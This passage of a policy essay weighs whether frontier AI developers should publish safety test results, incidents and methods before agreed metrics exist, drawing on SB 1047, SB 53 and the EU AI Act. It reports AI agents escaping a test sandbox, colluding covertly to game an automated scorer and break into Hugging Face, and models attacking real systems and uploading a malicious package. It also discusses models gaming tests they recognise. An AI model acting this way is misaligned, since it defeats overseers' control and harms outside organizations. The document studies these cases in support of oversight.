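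As a rough test of where methods are lacking, Stelling and colleagues imagined a company that matched the best framework on each criterion. It would score 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, which suggests that risk analysis may need methods the industry has not developed. But the median company scored only 20 percent on governance, and much of what was missing, such as an executive responsible for risk or an internal audit, doesn't require a new metric.

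In other cases a method exists, but there is no result. Human uplift trials are the clearest example, because companies had run or supported them for earlier models. Google DeepMind has also used a study with human participants to measure how far Gemini can change people's beliefs, while GPT-5.5's system card does not mention manipulation tests. Only some companies report resistance to jailbreaks, which Stanford HAI considers easier to compare across models than fairness.

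In other cases, developers have the information but have not published it, as with many test settings and the sample questions missing from the 2025 system cards. The same is partly true of thresholds. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Reed and colleagues urged it to share them more fully. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. A question about a pathogen could help an attacker, a published test could end up in training data, and details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues respond that a company can publish a single question with the sensitive parts removed and show the remaining details to an independent party.

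Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result. The Future of Life Institute and Stelling et al. both name this as a limitation of their work. A company could resolve this by publishing a list of the tests it ran, even without the scores.

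## Does the argument for waiting hold for frontier AI?

Politicians have used a version of the argument for waiting at least twice, to oppose a California bill in 2024 and to postpone European rules in 2026. Both disputes were much more about what AI companies must do than about what they must publish.

### Where people have made the argument

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm, and made the developers liable for some of that harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill relied partly on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that had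 recommended a tire grading scheme in 1968 under its old name. Lofgren pointed out that this guidance "does not yet exist". The standardized evaluations a developer would need to confirm that a system could cause critical harm did not exist either. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

A week later eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Lofgren, made the same point, saying that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024). The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, opposed the bill for its "lack of developed technical standards and guidance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

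This was a strong argument against liability, because a company can't follow guidance that nobody has written, and a court would struggle to decide whether it had tried. But after legislators amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly and welcomed its new public reporting requirements as a positive change. They still opposed the bill and still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge." So two of the most prominent people to assert P1 in this dispute did not conclude that disclosure should wait.

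The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. The European Commission proposed starting the duties once standards or other support tools were available, or by a set date at the latest. The final law instead has fixed dates, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the "delayed preparation of standards", along with delays in setting up national authorities, for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review notes that the change took effect on July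 27, six days before the original deadline.

Fixed dates answer one objection to P4, because companies can no longer gain time by slowing down the standards. The postponement also did not cover frontier models as such, since the duties on general-purpose AI models stayed in force, as the law firm Steptoe points out. Europe delayed its rules for hiring software but kept those for frontier models, whose risks are arguably harder to measure, so the lack of a standard evidently did not by itself determine which rules were delayed.

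No frontier developer seems to have publicly blamed immature methods for a late or missing system card. Some developers publish very little about safety, but it would be unfair to assume this is why. The nearest example is an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### P1: a metric is missing for some risks but not others

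P1 is plainly true of loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human oversight or seize power. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these tests. She adds that nobody can confidently limit the risk even over months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable.

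P1 is much weaker for cyberattacks, where success is easy to score and developers could quickly agree on the number of attempts. Deep uncertainty about loss of control doesn't justify a company withholding the results of its hacking tests.

Even for loss of control, investigators can publish useful evidence without a metric. During a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. METR investigated and published a report with an appendix on its methods. METR did not release its code or prompts, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

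### P2: figures would compete with assurances

The best argument for P2 is that AI test results are unusually easy to misread. Scores depend heavily on how the testers set up the model, and few readers of a headline will know the setup.

As with the tire grades, though, how misleading a figure is depends on what it is used for. A hacking score that is useless for ranking two companies' models may still show that one of them can break into a corporate network, which is enough for a bank deciding how urgently to update its software.

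If companies withheld the figures, the public would still hear industry leaders' claims about safety. In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, tells reporters that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speaks at the same event of "very real risks". Without evidence, a reader can only choose whom to believe. Cotra complains that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Rough results, with a description of how the company got them, would give outside experts something to check, though most of the public would still depend on those experts to interpret them.

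### P3: false reassurance is the main danger

If a test makes a safe model look dangerous, its developer may delay a useful product, or lawmakers may pass a rule that does little good. People can usually recover from these mistakes. The opposite error can be harder to undo, because a developer who wrongly believes a model is safe may give it access to systems where one serious failure does lasting damage.

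Publication could also make such errors more common. Once customers and investors compare companies on a published score for honesty, each company has a reason to raise its score, and the easiest way may be to train the model on situations that resemble the test. The developer could then no longer rely on the test to detect dishonesty, whereas the cigarette companies that gamed the tar test still knew how much smoke people inhaled.

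This is a serious argument against publishing a single alignment grade, but a weaker one for secrecy, because a developer can also train its models to pass internal tests. Publicity adds a commercial reward for doing so, and nobody has measured how much difference that reward makes.

Secrecy can also do harm. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. Outsiders might have pressed OpenAI to act if they had known, and the warnings did not depend on an agreed metric. P3 is therefore most convincing for reassuring behavioral scores that outsiders cannot check, and much less convincing for warnings, incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities.

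### P4: why standards may need disclosure first

Defenders of P4 can say that AI companies and governments are moving much faster than shipowners and carmakers did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. Six companies have promised the White House that they will have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31. If a sound metric were a few months away, it might be reasonable to hold back a doubtful figure until then.

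But a new organization still has to write its standards, and the tolerable wait may be very short. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by some estimates AI could train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as summer 2027. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim praises a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, but objects that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the date of that article, December 4, 2026, most of it would have taken effect in June 2028, about a year after the earliest of those estimates.

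Cotra makes a more fundamental objection, which reverses the order of events in P4. She thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards to keep the risk of losing control acceptably low. But she argues that people cannot yet have a useful conversation about them, because they do not share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, or how well that works. Her reasoning about how companies could reach that point runs roughly as follows:

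1. A shared standard has to set out practices that work at more than one company.
2. To find out whether a rival's practice works for it, a company needs enough detail to copy the practice on its own systems.
3. Social and legal obstacles make it very hard for competitors to exchange such details privately, so they learn mainly from one another's publications.
4. Those publications are rarely detailed enough.

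If she is right, a company that withholds its evidence until there is a standard helps to delay the standard.

Her third step is the most open to challenge. A standards body could let its members share evidence privately, so they could agree on methods without telling the public anything. Cotra says people have tried private sharing and found it very difficult, but a well-funded organization with the companies' backing might do better.

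Private sharing would still exclude outside scientists. Cotra points out that these scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. She expects that standards written with their help would balance safety and speed very differently. Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict to judge whether the evaluator is rigorous or too friendly to the company.

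Cotra's employer, METR, carries out the kind of investigations she recommends, so it could benefit if companies took her advice. But the openness she asks for would also expose METR's own mistakes, and her argument can be judged without trusting her motives. Experience with driverless cars supports her argument, since researchers worked out how to compare them with human drivers by using data that companies had already published or reported.

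Her argument supports publishing experiments, methods and the details of safety practices, because other people need these to build a standard. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a simple safety grade, from which a rival company would learn almost nothing.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers who act before they have good evidence may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm that a rule would have prevented. People who work on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma, and it underlies a wider debate about what "evidence-based" policy requires.

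Lofgren took the cautious side, saying in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". In her first letter on SB 1047, she had written of little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She and Eshoo also worried that a few large companies could influence the regulatory process to protect their power. Those companies might then defend a bad rule for years because it kept out smaller rivals.

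Waiting for evidence before requiring disclosure is a problem because AI companies hold much of that evidence. If companies don't have to share it, they largely decide when lawmakers have enough to act. If they don't disclose it, the public may have to learn from accidents. Duball attributes the surge of concern in September 2026 partly to many cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which had not happened when Lofgren wrote her letters.

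How long it makes sense to wait also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose an early rule has an even chance of being badly designed. A bad rule does 10 units of damage before anyone repeals it, and a good one prevents 5 units of harm a year. Waiting T years for a rule that is certain to be good is better only if

0.5 × 10 > 0.5 × 5 × T, that is, when T < 2.

A bad reporting rule usually does less damage than a bad liability rule, because a regulator can drop a bad question from next year's form. Reporting rules also prevent less harm directly. If a bad reporting rule does 1 unit of damage and a good one prevents 2 units a year, waiting for the good one makes sense only if it takes less than six months. These numbers are invented, and if disclosure prevented almost no harm, a long wait would do almost none. But the example shows why someone can sensibly oppose early liability rules and support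 early reporting, as Lofgren and Eshoo did.

California eventually took a similar approach. According to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the disclosure law that followed the veto, Newsom convened a working group that drew on empirical research and historical case studies. The bill, based on the group's recommendations, required the largest developers to publish their safety plans but did not set particular standards for those plans.

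### How frontier AI differs from the older industries

Developers replace their models within months. Suppose a company releases a new flagship every six months and experts need two years to agree on a test, about as long as oil companies took to write their standard for refineries. By then, the model that prompted the work will be four generations old. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already helped make the recommendations of a congressional AI task force "obsolete". Rapid change is a good reason to avoid writing detailed tests into law, but it weakens the case for delaying disclosure, because the information may come too late to be useful. Rapid change also limits the harm a misleading score can do, as long as people stop relying on the score once a new model comes out.

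An AI model, unlike a tire, may react to being tested. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehavior is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

If its successor misbehaves just as often but recognizes 98 percent of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.1 percent, so the new model looks five times safer than the old one even though it is no safer. This strengthens P2 and P3 for scores that measure a model's behavior. But it weakens P4, because later models may recognize tests that today's models do not, so nobody can say when the wait would end.

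Some test results could help attackers. Criminals may learn how to exploit a software flaw from a detailed account of how a model found it, and they may learn which model to try from a score alone. This is a strong reason to withhold certain details, but not to wait for a metric, because dangerous instructions would be just as dangerous after everyone agreed how to score them. Secrecy can also leave defenders unprepared. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

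There have been few AI disasters from which to estimate the probability of another. As with reactors, a record without accidents only puts an upper limit on the risk. If developers had released 300 frontier models without a catastrophe, that would rule out risks much above 1 percent per release, but not smaller ones that would still be alarming. The record would be even weaker evidence about the next model if that model were much more capable than the other 300. This lack of data strengthens P1 for any figure presented as the probability of a catastrophe. It also weakens the case for waiting, because the data that would settle the question would come from the disasters we hope to prevent. The best substitute is reports of near misses, which developers can publish without scoring them.

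Finally, the same model may write software, answer medical questions and control other programs, and safe behavior in one role does not guarantee it in another. An overall safety grade would have to weight these roles, and people could reasonably disagree about the weights forever. That is a good argument against publishing an overall grade. But if no single metric will ever cover every use, waiting for one makes little sense, and companies could instead report on each danger once it can be measured well enough.

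### Who would write the standard?

The most prominent proposal comes from the companies themselves. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body that would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

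Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The group would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still undefined, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A body without government oversight would differ in an important way from FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

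The companies have the best access to the models and much of the expertise, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient standard. The refinery case shows how an industry majority can shape what a metric counts. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the founders do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that these rivals would have little say in the standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

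Government institutes would be more independent of the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but 李 reports that some people planning the industry body doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up. CAISI and the industry body have not settled how they would divide the work.

Three proposals in Congress would give the Commerce Department a much larger role. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and models would have to meet government standards. The MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and it is still a discussion draft. Trump still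 opposed federal legislation when Duball wrote in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

Formal standards organizations have long experience negotiating technical rules among companies, governments and other interested parties. They are working on standards for the AI Act, and Danish Standards says that work continues despite the postponement. But those standards cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools and do not directly address whether a frontier model might resist human control. Delays in finishing them also led Europe to postpone its rules.

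Independent evaluators could start soonest. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises to do the same. Altman also says OpenAI need not wait for legislation to address safety. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

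No one has settled what they should look for, either. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the companies have promised to monitor "critical areas" that still lack a full definition. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless it also comes with measurement standards and a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

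Bogen's warning is a good reason to develop standards quickly, but the six companies have not treated the lack of standards as a reason to delay the audits. The first auditors will have to choose their own imperfect methods. If they publish those methods along with their findings, whoever writes the standard can build on them.

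## What to disclose about frontier AI before metrics are agreed

A developer without an agreed metric can still publish what it tested, how it tested it and what went wrong. Evidence from cars, hospitals and chemical plants supports publishing raw results, keeping measurements comparable over time and reporting incidents. The case for the other practices below, such as setting deadlines for releasing withheld material, rests mostly on judgment. Nobody has yet measured how much any of these practices improves AI safety.

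### One test result, published in full

Suppose a developer gives a model 50 hacking tasks and the model solves 12 of them, or 24 percent. The developer had decided beforehand to treat 30 percent as dangerous. Its system card could report the result in two words, "below threshold", or it could publish something like this (all the figures are invented):

| Item | What the developer publishes |
| --- | --- |
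| Result | 12 of 50 tasks solved, or 24 percent; 95 percent interval about 14 to 37 percent; a file with the outcome of every task |
| Threshold | 30 percent with one attempt per task, fixed before testing |
| Setup | The released model with safeguards off, standard hacking tools, six hours per task |
| Ten attempts per task | 21 of 50 solved, or 42 percent |
| Safeguards on | 1 of 50 solved with one attempt |
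| Human baseline | Eight professional security testers with the same tools and time; the median tester solved 31 |
| Known faults | Five tasks turned out to be impossible; without them the score is 12 of 45, or 27 percent |
| Limits | No defenders respond to the attack; outsiders with better tools might get a higher score |
| Next review | When the next model comes out, or in six months if that is sooner |

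The interval shows how much the luck of the draw could have affected the score. If the model's true success rate on tasks like these is r, its score on 50 of them will usually fall within

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / 50)

of r. The interval contains every r for which a score of 24 percent would be unsurprising in this sense. At the bottom of the interval, r is 0.143 and the margin is 0.097, which add up to 0.24. At the top, r is 0.374, and subtracting a margin of 0.134 gives 0.24 again.

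The threshold of 30 percent is inside the interval. A model with a true rate of exactly 30 percent would solve 12 or fewer tasks more than a fifth of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. The same success rate on 200 tasks would narrow the interval to about 19 to 30 percent, which still wouldn't quite establish that the model is below the threshold. Reporting only "below threshold" would also leave out that the model solves 42 percent of the tasks when it gets ten attempts, as a real attacker might.

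The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the testers gave the model poor tools, adding more tasks would produce a more precise underestimate, so the reader needs the setup and the limits as well as the interval.

The row about impossible tasks has a precedent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, found that the hacking benchmark OpenAI was using contained tasks that nobody could have completed as intended. A reader who has the outcome of every task can remove the broken ones and recalculate the score, much as researchers applied their own toxicity weights to the pounds of chemicals that factories had reported.

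The developer could fill in most of the table with little effort, apart from the human baseline. The STREAM checklist includes many of the same details, and the leading developers already publish some of them.

The main objection is that headlines will quote the 24 percent and leave out everything else. The press apparently ignored the government's warnings about its first lists of hospital deaths. New York's surgery reports got better coverage once officials put more effort into explaining them to reporters, but that is only one case. A developer can at least put the range in the same sentence as the score. Saying only "below threshold" is just as easy to misread and gives experts nothing to check.

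### Results before and after safeguards

In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission could have published two estimates of the harm from a reactor accident, one with the safety systems working and one with them failing. Comparing them would have shown how much depended on those systems, but the Commission published neither. AI developers can make the same comparison by testing a model with and without its safeguards.

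*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses four models from 2024 to show why readers need both results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent.

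The two models look equally dangerous if you compare only their knowledge scores. Refusal rates alone would put o1 level with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied with fewer than 15 percent of the requests. But Gemini answered only 45 percent of the questions correctly, so it would be less useful to a criminal who got past its safeguards. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and used harmless questions as a stand-in, so their results demonstrate the method but are not a safety assessment.

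Some developers already report both kinds of result, as OpenAI did for o1 and Meta did for Muse Spark's risk rating on biological and chemical weapons.

Testing models without safeguards can be dangerous. OpenAI was testing its models with their cyber safeguards switched off when the models broke into Hugging Face. But a developer that never runs such tests won't know what its model could do for someone who steals it or skillfully jailbreaks it, so stronger containment is a better answer than not testing.

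Publishing a model's score when tested without its safeguards could also show criminals which model is most worth attacking. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing a broad range and giving the exact score to government testers. Nobody has shown how much such scores help criminals, so how much detail to publish is a matter of judgment.

### Replacing a test without losing the trend

When a developer switches to a harder test, it can check whether an ability has grown by running the old and new models on both tests. Suppose last year's model scored 80 percent on the old test and this year's model scores 50 percent on the new one. If the new model also scores 95 percent on the old test, and the old model scores only 20 percent on the new one, the ability has grown a great deal, even though the first two scores alone suggest a decline.

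The tire grades show both the value of such an overlap and a way it can fail. NHTSA tested each new batch of monitoring tires alongside the previous batch, but the older tires had probably aged in storage, and the grades drifted upward for years. Scores on an AI test can also drift upward, because its questions leak into training data and raise later models' scores without making the models more capable. Developers can guard against this by keeping some questions of the same kind unpublished.

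Overlapping tests take computing time and require the developer to keep old models in working order. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that outsiders need access to a model after newer versions replace it to repeat earlier tests. A test on which every model scores near 100 percent is of little use for ranking new models, but a sudden fall in the score would be a warning that training had suppressed an ability or that the model was holding back.

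Provisional metrics also need a review date. The FTC kept its guidance on tar ratings until 2008, 25 years after there was strong public evidence that rated nicotine yields were a poor guide to how much nicotine smokers took in. A review date alone might not have helped, since the agency asked for public comment on the problem in 1983 and then changed nothing. It would have been safer for the guidance to lapse unless the agency could justify renewing it.

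*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for audits of AI companies, under which findings would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. It warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Companies could abuse reviews to drop embarrassing metrics. xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its framework after one of its models scored above some of them. A company that retires a metric should therefore publish a final result on it and explain the change. Frequent changes would also make scores harder to compare, so the company should run the old and new tests side by side for a time.

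### Withholding with a reason, a date and a recipient

Readers of METR's report can see where OpenAI removed something. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from its models' reasoning, and METR paraphrased the rest in curly brackets. Where OpenAI cut details of how the main model was trained and used, a note in the text gives the subject and the reason. METR also stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore judge how much the gaps matter, which they couldn't do when the Atomic Energy Commission hid a whole study.

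The notes give no date by which OpenAI will reconsider. A company could easily add one, but a date can have little effect unless someone enforces it. In the refinery industry, the American Petroleum Institute expected to publish 2014 results for named companies, but its public figures are still national totals.

Companies may object that some secrets never become safe to publish. A question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous will be as harmful in five years as it is now. Many other reasons for secrecy expire, for example once engineers have fixed a software flaw. By the deadline, companies should therefore have to reconsider their reason for withholding information and say whether it still applies.

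Results that could help attackers can go to the people who need to act on them. Under California law, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another schedule they set, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement works in practice.

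A restricted channel can be used to hide information from the public. Most American restaurant inspections, for example, once sat in government files that diners never saw. To prevent this, the company or agency can tell the public that a restricted report exists, what it is about and who received it. Campaigners and journalists would then know what to ask for, and the notice would not tell attackers how to carry out an attack.

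### Incident reports and their corrections

Developers can report incidents without scoring them, and crash reports for driverless cars were useful years before anyone could use them to make fair comparisons. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records and said it would update its account if any details changed.

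In its July report, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and reported a fourth incident that it had missed in its first search.

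The company's researchers reran the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. They found that clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, unless that evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

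If P3 is right, a misleading early account does more harm than silence. Here the wrong diagnosis went uncorrected for only a few weeks, and in the meantime the affected organizations and other developers learned of the danger. If Anthropic had waited until it understood the incidents, other developers would have had one less reason to check their own tests. The first account could still have done harm if it had led them to fix only their networks and ignore their models' behavior.

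Anthropic also published the complete record of the most worrying run, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. Outsiders can use this record to check the company's interpretation.

Anthropic's figures are harder to turn into a rate. The company widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. But most of those records had little in common with the hacking tests where the four incidents happened, so dividing four by 481 million would understate how often such incidents occur in those tests. A useful rate would count only runs in which the model had both a hacking task and internet access.

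According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies log all incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of developers and users, and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones. Logging takes staff time, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents and may seem more dangerous than a careless rival. The company could make that comparison a little fairer by publishing how many runs it searched and how it searched them.

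### Outside investigators who publish their evidence

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the fullest example so far of the openness that Cotra, one of its investigators, has argued for. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

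How far to trust these findings depends on the terms of the investigation. Researchers have proposed attaching an audit card to such work, which sets out who did it, what they could see and what might have influenced them. METR published enough about its terms to fill one in:

| Question | METR's investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Who investigated? | Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group |
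| What was the scope? | OpenAI set the dates; its safeguards, the extent of the breach and its planned fixes were excluded |
| How long did they have? | Six days at OpenAI, up from a planned two |
| Who paid? | METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
| What did they see? | The messages, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers |
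| What could they not do? | Run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Who could edit the report? | OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public |

On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 records chosen by a simpler search. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project, and only then discovered that it was the name of an agent that organized much of the work. METR also traced 100 randomly chosen messages to check what was missing, and estimated that it had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

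METR disclosed a bigger weakness in how it read the records. They were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. METR also acknowledged that when it made some decisions about the report, it knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

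A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to grant, by law if necessary, the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after plane crashes. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary investigations in the long run, but a weaker one to this investigation, because its published terms and redactions let the commenter see the problem.

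Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for how much access evaluators get when testing models for dangerous abilities. At AL1, evaluators can query a model and get minimal information about it. At AL2, they can see some of its internal workings and get substantial information. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also takes up company staff time and raises the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage both problems with safeguards used in other industries, such as secure reading rooms. Evaluators also benefit from more time. Two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

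METR's investigation is hard to place on this scale because METR saw a lot of confidential material but could not query the main model at all. A single number can obscure such differences, so an evaluator should also list what it could and could not do.

Brundage and colleagues grade how confident a reader can be in an audit, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, the best that anyone achieves today, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

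Auditors can have a lot of access and still give the public little reason for confidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in response to companies' promises to let outsiders observe their operations. An auditor might work in a company's office for a year and then publish only that the company's safety practices were adequate. METR had six days of access, but readers can examine much of what it found. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of each audit and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

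### California's law and its first year

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The California State Assembly analysis describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that these companies must update their safety frameworks every year.

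The law sets no standards for these disclosures, so it requires companies to explain their own methods rather than waiting for agreed metrics. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their practices while giving government the power to check their claims. The approach is partly meant to produce the evidence that future laws will need.

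A company judged by its own promises has a reason to make them vague. The first known dispute came within weeks, when a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Publishing the promises still lets outsiders make such claims and compare companies' wording, but someone with access to the company has to settle those claims.

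The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap, because OpenAI had no duty to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but by KQED's account this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The law, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, but the model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

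Legislators could close this gap, which has little to do with metrics, by requiring a report whenever a model gets into an outside organization's systems without permission, whether or not the model was being tested. The public might still not hear of these break-ins, because the reports go to the state and companies don't have to publish them.

Other critics say SB 53 lacks the outside auditors that Wiener's original bill would have empowered. The governor's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency may be too slow if a catastrophe is about to happen, and that officials would need emergency powers to act on what they learned.

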